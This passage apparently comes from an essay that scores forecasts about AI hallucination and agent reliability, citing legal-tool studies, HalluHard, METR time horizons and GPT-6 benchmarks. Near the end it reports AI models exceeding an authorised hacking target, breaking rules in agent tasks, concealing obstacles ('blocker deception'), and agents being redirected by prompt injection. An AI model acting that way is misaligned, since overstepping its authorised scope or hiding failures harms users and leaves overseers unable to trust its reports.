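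A fixed reward can also stop a model from learning to answer questions. *KARL* (2026), which trained a small Meta model on factual questions, describes this "abstention trap". In this kind of training, the model tries each question several times, and attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. If the model gives six wrong answers in eight attempts, worth −1 each, and abstains twice, for zero, training reinforces the abstentions. If most questions go this way at the start, the model soon abstains on nearly everything. All eight attempts then earn the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from, even on questions it could have learned to answer. *KARL* tries to avoid this by adapting the reward to what the model knows.

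Some grading has already changed. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same kind of net score as AA-Omniscience, though its one-point penalty for a wrong answer is too lenient for medicine or law. Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess, so the industry has not settled on one solution.

### Verdicts on both sides

| Entry | Habib | Bender | LeCun | Daniela Amodei |
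|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | Head of a start-up that helped train language models | Academic critic | Meta scientist promoting another design | President of Anthropic |
| Exact words | "Within a year" | "This isn't fixable" | "not fixable (without a major redesign)" | "there will be some rate" |
| Date | 16 April 2024 | 1 August 2023 | 28 March 2024 | 1 August 2023 |
| Deadline | 16 April 2025 | None | None | None |
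| Resolution criterion | False answers rare on hard questions, with no large loss of correct ones | Refuted if a widely used model stops hallucinating | Refuted if this happens without a major redesign | Refuted if a model's error rate reaches zero |
| Reason offered | Pretrained models are already calibrated | Models only produce likely text | Errors compound with length | Models predict the next word |
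| Verdict at the deadline | Not met | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| Verdict in December 2026 | Not met | Not checkable | Not checkable | Not checkable |

OpenAI published the o3 and o4-mini system card on the day Habib's year ended, and o3 answered 51% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon has come closest since, getting about 2% of the questions on AA-Omniscience wrong in October 2026, but it answered only 48% correctly. Fortune's headline supports a more generous reading of Habib's prediction, that hallucination would be "solvable" within a year. Checking answers for consistency, a technique already known in 2024, removes many errors but also some correct answers. On that reading, the prediction was partly met, though not by the method Habib had in mind.

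Bender's and Amodei's statements fit everything measured so far, since no widely used model has stopped hallucinating. Amodei's statement is so modest that almost any result would fit it. Bender also predicted that the remaining errors would be harder to notice, which is a more informative forecast. Researchers could check it by measuring how many errors readers catch in old and new models' answers, but no such measurements seem to exist.

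LeCun gave no date for his conclusion, so it can't be checked, but his argument fails as a general account of these models. It assumes a constant error rate with no recovery, and reasoning and voting have let models work reliably for far longer than that would allow. His slides also list reasoning and mathematics among these models' weaknesses, but reasoning models overcame much of that weakness within a year.

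LeCun set a rough deadline for a related forecast. In May 2023 he gave auto-regressive models, which generate one token after another, a "very short" shelf life of about five years, according to notes published as *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023). He was still calling them doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The five years end around May 2028. Judging the forecast will require deciding whether systems that vote on, check and revise their answers count as auto-regressive, because the models inside them may still produce one token at a time.

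## Jensen Huang, 2024: stop errors by making the model look things up

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the designer of most of the world's AI chips, proposed to fix hallucination by making the model look up every answer before giving it. He told reporters at the company's developer conference in March 2024 that the problem was solvable. "The AI shouldn't just answer; it should do research first," he said, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024). The model would compare what it found with established facts and discard any answer that failed the check, as Maruccia explained in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence*. Huang also wanted models to admit when they didn't know, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable*.

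Eight months later Huang was more cautious. In an interview at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, he said that users still had to decide for themselves whether an answer was hallucinated. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* quotes him as saying that answers "you largely trust" were several years off, and that "in the meantime, we have to keep increasing our computation", which requires the kind of hardware Nvidia sells.

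Huang said on CNBC in February 2026 that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* called this false, but said he may have meant that AI hallucinates "significantly less".

| Entry | March 2024 | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | Head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips | Same | Same |
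| Exact words | "it should do research first" | "several years away" | "no longer hallucinating" |
| Date | By 20 March 2024 | By 25 November 2024, when Rusanov reported it | 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government |
| Deadline | None | November 2027 at the earliest, if "several" means at least three | None, as it describes the present |
| Resolution criterion | False answers rare once models search | Users can rely on most answers without checking them | Leading models make hardly any false statements |
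| Reason offered | Models can check answers against sources | More computation | None in the quoted remark |
| Verdict at the deadline | No deadline | Not yet due | Not met |
| Verdict in December 2026 | Not checkable as a forecast | Not yet due | Not met |

The February remark is wrong even on the generous reading, because two months earlier OpenAI had found a major error in about one in 17 of GPT-5.2's answers. Huang gave no deadline in his March remark, but companies were already selling retrieval by then, so researchers could test whether it worked.

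### How retrieval works and where it fails

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare retrieval to an open-book exam. Systems differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software converts each document in a collection into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the documents with the closest numbers. Many systems combine this with an ordinary keyword search.
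3. The software filters the results and puts the best passages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. The language model writes an answer, usually with citations.

In the last step, the model still picks likely words, as it would without the retrieved passages. The passages make correct words much more likely, but nothing forces the model to follow them.

The search can find the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. The search had probably matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short ruling.

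The model can also find the right document and misread it. In a dispute over the online game *Second Life*, a court wrote that the game's maker had announced it would recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's AI tool reported that the court itself had recognised those rights.

Other times, the citation doesn't support the claim. Lexis+ AI described a California rule about searching a car for a driver's identity papers and cited *People v. Lopez*, a case that overturned that rule. A lawyer who only checked that the case existed would have missed the error.

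Sometimes the document itself is false. Crovitz describes a website that published an invented story about the suicide of Benjamin Netanyahu's psychiatrist, apparently by having AI rewrite a satirical article from 2010. Iranian government broadcasters repeated it. A model that found the story and summarised it accurately would still be wrong. Huang's plan to compare answers with established facts would help only if somebody had already established the relevant facts.

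Abstention matters as much with retrieval as without it. Suppose the search finds the right document for 90% of questions, and the model answers correctly from it 95% of the time. If the model guesses wrongly whenever the search fails, 14.5% of its answers are wrong. If it says "I don't know" instead, only 4.5% are wrong, though 10% of the questions go unanswered. The second system is close to what Huang described, but it requires the model to detect when the search has returned the wrong document.

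### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Retrieval seemed likely to succeed in law, because publishers already had large, well-organised collections of cases and statutes. Vendors advertised it as a finished solution. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval in the company's Westlaw tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

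Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before running the tests, so that they wouldn't choose ones that made the tools look bad.

| Type of question | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Legal doctrine, bar exam questions, what a court decided |
| Place or time | 70 | Rules that differ between courts or have changed |
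| False premise | 22 | Whether the tool corrects a user's mistake |
| Factual recall | 30 | Simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion |

The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations for their key claims, as incomplete. A fourth person graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with them on 85% of the sample.

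The last column below shows the share of hallucinations among answers that weren't incomplete.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval probably helped, but it did not come close to eliminating hallucinations. With about 200 questions, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw, too small for either tool's true rate to be "nearly zero".

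Ask Practical Law AI looks as good as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. It searched a collection of practical guides instead of the full body of case law, so it often had no suitable document.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained an error. The actual figure was 44%, so length explains a little under half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

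Whether the LexisNexis promise was true depends on what "linked" means. The promise was false if it meant that the citations support the tool's answers. It may have been largely true if it meant only that every link leads to a real case, but Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could then link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, in response to every question and still count as free of hallucinations. LexisNexis later wrote that "our promise is not perfection" but repeated the claim about linked citations.

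### Thomson Reuters' objections and the second test

The first version of Stanford's study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI tool. The only Thomson Reuters product it tested was Ask Practical Law AI, and a company spokesperson told Law360 that legal research of this kind was "not its intended use". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) agreed that the comparison with LexisNexis was unfair.

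The criticism was right about the product, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the study came out. The researchers put the same questions to the tool between 23 and 27 May, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the product the company had called unsuitable. A writer at 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, who had criticised the first version, called the updated research "rigorous and insightful".

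Thomson Reuters then objected to the results. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Practice Source. The choice of questions could account for some of the gap between 90% and 42%. More than a third of the Stanford questions concerned rules that vary by place or have changed, which are harder than many everyday queries. But the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, so trick questions don't explain the gap, and hallucination rates were also high on the general questions. If Dahn's figure is right, up to one answer in ten still contained a mistake or was incomplete, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero".

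Some of the disagreement is about what "hallucination" means. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for cases and statutes that don't exist, while another applied it to any plausible answer that was completely false. A company that uses the first definition in its advertising and lets customers assume the second can make its product sound more reliable than it is.

The study refutes the advertising of 2023 and early 2024, but it is a poor guide to the tools lawyers use now. LexisNexis released a second generation of its product soon after the tests, and the study did not appear in a law journal until April 2025. A year later, when the results were two years old, LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) still recommended the study to lawyers.

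### Counting invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin's database records legal decisions that involve hallucinated material. He logged more than 30 of them in May 2025 alone, as Axios reported. A growing list of such cases looks like evidence that models are getting worse, but the count depends on three things:

number of cases = filings prepared with AI × share with invented material left in × share that someone catches

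Suppose lawyers and people representing themselves use AI to prepare 20,000 court filings a month. If 0.3% contain invented material and courts catch half of those, the database gains 30 cases a month. If the number of filings then triples, the share with invented material falls to 0.15%, and courts catch 80% of those, the database gains 72 cases a month, even though each filing is half as likely to contain invented material.

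Lawyers' use of AI and judges' vigilance about it were both rising early on. Magesh and colleagues report that at least 41 of the 100 largest American law firms had begun using AI by January 2024. By that May, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit its use. Nobody can calculate an error rate from Charlotin's count without knowing how many filings involve AI. The count does show that lawyers and litigants were still submitting invented material two years after such cases first made headlines.

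The number of decisions in the database could also fall while courts received just as much false information, if retrieval replaced invented cases with misread ones. An invented case is easy to expose because the other side looks for it and can't find it. It takes much longer to check a real case that says the opposite of what a lawyer claims. Magesh and colleagues consider this kind of error potentially more dangerous.

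### News: Crovitz's forecast for 2024

Crovitz also based his forecast that models would "begin to stop" inventing things in 2024 partly on their ability to look things up. Microsoft's chatbot could consult NewsGuard's catalogue of false stories and its ratings of news sites. Crovitz wrote that, as a result, the chatbot often cited reliable sources and identified catalogued stories as false.

| Entry | Crovitz's forecast |
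|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | Co-head of NewsGuard, which sells data to AI companies |
| Exact words | 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up |
| Date | Late 2023 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2024 |
| Resolution criterion | Fewer false answers on the same test |
| Reason offered | Paying customers insist on trustworthy information |
| Verdict at the deadline | Met on short factual questions |
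| Verdict in December 2026 | Met |

In 2024, o1-preview gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than GPT-4o did, which is enough to meet such a modest forecast. But SimpleQA contains no breaking news, so it is weak evidence about the false stories that worried Crovitz.

NewsGuard's own tests are more directly relevant to news, but it took the false stories for its 2023 test of ChatGPT and Bard from its own database, and it sells AI companies access to a catalogue of such stories. A chatbot whose developer buys the catalogue could therefore do very well on a similar test without getting better at recognising false stories that NewsGuard hasn't listed. This doesn't make the 2023 results wrong, but someone else would need to confirm a better score from a paying customer.

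Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a different kind of test in 2026, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others were about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

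Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions. Most of the errors were ones that retrieval should prevent. Some chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. This last kind of error is hard to notice because the rule is real and the reader may have no reason to suspect that Scotland has a different one.

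Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers from each chatbot. That is enough to show whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day, but 22 questions are too few to give a reliable error rate for news and public affairs in general. The results also don't measure improvement since NewsGuard's 2023 test, which tried to draw out falsehoods.

### HalluHard: long answers with and without search

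Huang's remedy has largely worked for questions with one short answer that is easy to find online. GPT-5 got about half of SimpleQA right from memory, while its reasoning version with web search reached 95.1%, close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested this approach on harder material. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming, with some of the legal questions taken from the Stanford study. Another model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. They told the model under test to cite a source for its factual claims.

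For the first three subjects, an automated judge took five claims at random from each answer. It looked for each cited source, opened the full text where it could, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In programming, the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist, and counted hallucinations by answer instead of by claim.

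| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by less than a third. Rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming, but those increases could be chance. Claude's 33% in law isn't comparable to Westlaw's 33% in the Stanford study, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of answers.

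The researchers also counted the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions:

| Share of claims | Source wrong or missing | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 30% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references from both models, but it was much less effective at making claims match their sources, especially for GPT-5.2. The LexisNexis advertising left the same problem unaddressed, since a citation can exist without supporting the sentence it is attached to.

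Part of the gap arose because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often and Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages, which probably explains some of Claude's advantage. A model that could read the papers would presumably misreport them less often, so this part of the problem looks fixable.

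The rates also overstate how many of the statements were false, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to the wrong source. That standard is reasonable for lawyers and scientists, who need the source, but stricter than most people would apply to a chat. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human graders 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

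In the subjects that required citations, the error rate rose as conversations got longer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, because each reply is based on the whole conversation, including the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had found the same effect in their running totals. In programming, the error rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

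HalluHard also provides some evidence on Huang's November argument that more computation would lead to trustworthy answers. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 29% with a little, then rose to 34% at the medium setting and fell to 26% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources when they reasoned for longer, which gave them more chances to get one wrong.

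In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about works of art and research papers, some obscure and some invented. Models often declined to answer when the work didn't exist, but tended to guess when it was real and little known. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure work appears in the training text just enough to make a guess worthwhile. Obscure works are where a model most needs to search, and to say so if it finds nothing.

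## Predictions that AI agents would act dependably, 2024 to 2026

When a chatbot gets a hotel date wrong, the user can still notice before booking, but an agent may pay for the wrong date before anyone notices. Anyone who predicted useful agents was therefore also predicting that they would make fewer errors, or at least that someone would catch the errors in time.

### Mustafa Suleyman, 2024: consistent action at GPT-6 scale

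Suleyman left Inflection in March 2024 to run Microsoft AI, which is responsible for the Copilot assistant and the Bing search engine. In a podcast episode dated 20 June, the investor Seth Rosenberg asked him how far chatbots were from agents that could complete a whole task (Product-Led AI, *Mustafa Suleyman on Defining Intelligence*, 2024).

Suleyman replied that it was "pretty hard" to get models to follow instructions consistently in unfamiliar settings. He thought this would take 100 times more training computation, so "not GPT-5 but more like GPT-6 scale models". He then said it would be "2 years before we have systems that can really take actions". These quotations come from the transcript *Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence*, which wrongly dates the conversation to December 2023. Digital Trends' *The Microsoft AI CEO just dropped a huge hint about GPT-5* quotes nearly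 identical words.

His example was booking a restaurant for two people, which he counted as four to six steps. The agent has to check both calendars, agree on a time, find a free table, sign in and enter a credit card. Each step needs exactly the right command in the right order, whereas many different poems can satisfy a request for a poem. He said that an agent that is right 80% of the time is no use to consumers, because it fails one time in five, and that the question was whether agents could reach 99%.

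If a booking has six independent steps, an agent that completes 80% of bookings gets about 96% of steps right. To complete 99% of bookings, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right, which means cutting its error rate per step by a factor of roughly 22. Suleyman expected more computation to achieve this because, he said, each tenfold increase in computation had made models more precise.

Some reports changed Suleyman's forecast. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI* says he expected models to act "mostly autonomously within two years", although he called full autonomy dangerous in the same interview. A post on X, which Digital Trends reproduces, merged two of his sentences into a forecast of "consistent action" in two years. Suleyman had predicted consistency from GPT-6-scale models and, separately, systems that can "really take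 actions" within two years. The forecast could therefore be judged leniently, by whether agents were doing useful work by June 2026, or strictly, by whether they had reached 99% reliability.

### Suleyman and Altman on 2025

Suleyman's next forecast was easier to meet. He wrote in *Agents of action* that in 2025 AI "will start to do things on your behalf". He admitted that useful agents still faced "many formidable hurdles", including connecting to other companies' systems. He also expected people to be "fussing" less about hallucinations within a year, a more modest forecast than his 2023 one.

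In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Fortune (2025) reported the forecast alongside rumours that OpenAI had already built human-level AI. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, soon gave more concrete examples, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

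A year later, the author Cal Newport wrote in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that "none of that ended up happening". He described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Gary Marcus told Newport that language models would never be able to deliver on such promises.

Newport made an exception for programming, but he dated the success of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to "previous years". Both were new in 2025, so their success supports Altman's prediction.

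Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft's own agent could shop online but "doesn't always get it right", and that it was not yet generally available. It asked for permission before each action. He expected it to work within six months, a year or "maybe worst case, 18 months". Asked whether the interviewer would be able to buy Christmas presents with an autonomous agent a year later, he said it was "highly likely". That forecast can be checked in mid-December 2026, though the result may depend on whether an agent that keeps asking for permission counts as autonomous.

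### Andrej Karpathy, 2025: the decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, thought the industry was predicting too much too soon. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. By "agent" he meant something like an employee or an intern. He said companies weren't giving agents such jobs because "they just don't work". In his view, they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people told them.

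His ten-year figure was a guess, based on about 15 years of watching other people's forecasts fail. He also argued that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, which he called the "march of nines". Going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as reaching 90% did, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much again. A company with an impressive demonstration that works 90% of the time may therefore have done only a quarter of the work needed for 99.99%.

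The definition of "agent" matters a great deal here. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he wrote *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, where he noted that Karpathy was using the word differently. Karpathy used coding agents every day and found them "extremely impressive".

His view of those agents soon changed. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". The Decoder called this a dramatic reversal, and the post does show that he had underestimated how quickly coding agents would improve. But programming is only one job an employee might do, so his forecast remains open until about 2035.

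| Entry | Suleyman, 2024 | Suleyman, for 2025 | Altman | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | Head of Microsoft AI, which makes Copilot | Same | Head of OpenAI | Researcher with his own education start-up |
| Exact words | "more like GPT-6 scale models" | "will start to do things on your behalf" | Agents may "join the workforce" | "the decade of agents" |
| Date | 20 June 2024 | Around the end of 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 |
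| Deadline | June 2026, or the arrival of GPT-6 | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 | About October 2035 |
| Resolution criterion | 99% success on tasks with several steps in unfamiliar settings | The public can use agents that complete some tasks | Agents do much of the work in some occupation, and companies' output changes | Companies can use agents as they use employees |
| Reason offered | More computation brings more precision | Models can now see the user's screen | None in the quoted passage | Agents still lack several basic abilities |
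| Verdict at the deadline | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not yet due |
| Verdict in December 2026 | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not yet due |

On the lenient reading, Suleyman's 2024 forecast came true early, at least in programming. He also said that agents would "definitely" manage narrow kinds of action before GPT-6, and they did. Altman used the word "may", so his forecast could not fail if taken literally. On the card, it counts as a prediction that agents would join the workforce, which they began to do in one occupation.

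### Task length at 50%, 80% and 99% success

The research group METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. It times human experts on a set of software tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and runs the agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR finds the 80% horizon in the same way.

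According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon in January 2026, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year and decided within weeks that this was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure such models well.

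Half of all attempts at a 12-hour task would still fail. Ord's two models of how risk changes during a task give a rough idea of what a 12-hour horizon means at higher success rates. These are calculations, not METR measurements:

| Chance of success | Task length, constant risk per hour | Task length, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

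Even if the 99% row is only a rough guide, an agent can impress researchers with a day's work and still fall short of Suleyman's standard on a short errand.

The falling-risk model also shows why capability can seem to grow faster than reliability when both are improving. If the 50% horizon rises from 5 hours to 12, the chance of completing a one-hour task rises from about 77% to 86%, so the horizon more than doubles while failures on that task fall by less than 40%.

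Under the same model, adding a nine of reliability on short tasks, which means cutting failures to a tenth, requires a horizon about 46 times longer, or five and a half doublings. Cotra writes that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, each nine takes about three years. This agrees with Karpathy's idea that every nine takes a similar effort, and the pace is not far from the two or three nines he remembered from five years at Tesla. If horizons keep growing as fast as they did in early 2026, each nine will take less time.

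### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

METR's horizons combine successes from many different tasks, so they can't show whether an agent would solve the same task again. τ-bench measures this by repeating each task. But Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original test's 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers. An agent that handles such a task correctly may be marked wrong every time, which makes it look less capable and less dependable than it is.

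Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, therefore used only the 26 sound airline tasks, together with 165 research and file-handling tasks from GAIA. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it means for an agent | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It behaves the same way when run again | Five runs of every task |
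| Robustness | It still works when conditions change | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Its confidence shows when it is likely to fail | The agent's rating of its own work, compared with the result |
| Safety | Its failures do little damage | How often it broke a rule, and how serious the harm was |

They average the first three into the overall score and report safety separately. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would have a high average.

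Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a problem in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Safety improved much more, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

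The study's scoring method may partly explain the slow progress in consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, the agent's outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Suppose an old model always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 60. A new model always solves the same 40 and solves each of the others half the time. Accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, while outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.4. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. Most customers would be better off with the new model, though a company may well prefer failures it can anticipate.

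*One Success Isn't Reliability* showed that the gap remains under pass^20, a measure that gives no credit for consistent failure. The Princeton study also tested no model newer than mid-2026, so it can't show what happened when GPT-6 arrived.

### What GPT-6 could do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about two and a half months after the two years in Suleyman's forecast ended. Astra is the obvious model on which to test the forecast, although its name alone doesn't show that it met his condition, since OpenAI can call a model GPT-6 however much computation went into it.

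OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0, partial credit) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Professional work (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Reverse-engineering software (SRE-Bench), one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Same test, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Misbehaviour in risky computer tasks (lower is better) | 22.0% | 2.4% |

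Astra reaches 99% only in the fourth row, which measures capability. To get that result, a user would need four attempts and a way to recognise the one that worked. The OSWorld figure includes credit for unfinished work, so Astra probably completed fewer than 72.6% of the tasks.

The strict version of Suleyman's forecast fails both in June 2026 and with the first GPT-6 model. His forecast was about consistent behaviour in "novel environments", and on business tasks Astra's pass^20 was below Claude Opus 5's 48%. However, these tests are hard, and none of them measures simple bookings, where Astra might reach 99%. An agent can fail most of AutomationBench and still book restaurants very well.

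Agents can become much safer to use before they become much better at finishing tasks. In the last row, Astra misbehaved about one-ninth as often as Sol, though the company's researchers chose those tasks to provoke harmful behaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. In another test, OpenAI gave the models a difficult or impossible hacking task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

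### Real work and unreported obstacles

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to automate parts of its own work. Its researcher Anson Ho made a first attempt in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. In a larger test that October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The models had to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it applies to people.

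*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. The score is the share of a marking scheme that a model satisfied, not the share of tasks it finished properly, so a report can earn two-thirds of the marks and still be unfit to publish.

In the November follow-up, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, however. In research, models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would have been a poor safeguard.

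The two leading models scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, despite the 17-point difference in real work. A company choosing an agent by its benchmark scores could have missed that difference.

Some users found GPT-6.2 erratic as well. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), reports that eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable. These are first impressions from a few prominent users and are much weaker evidence than Epoch's grading.

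OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two of the company's tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces.

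Unreported failures can cancel out a gain in accuracy. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks and reports nine out of ten failures. The user receives bad work without warning in 1% of tasks. If a newer agent fails 8% of its tasks but reports six out of ten failures, that figure rises to 3.2%, so the user has to check more of the work even though the agent is more accurate.

Agents also face prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page or in an email redirects them. OpenAI has said this problem may never be fully solved.

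### How coding agents succeeded without full reliability

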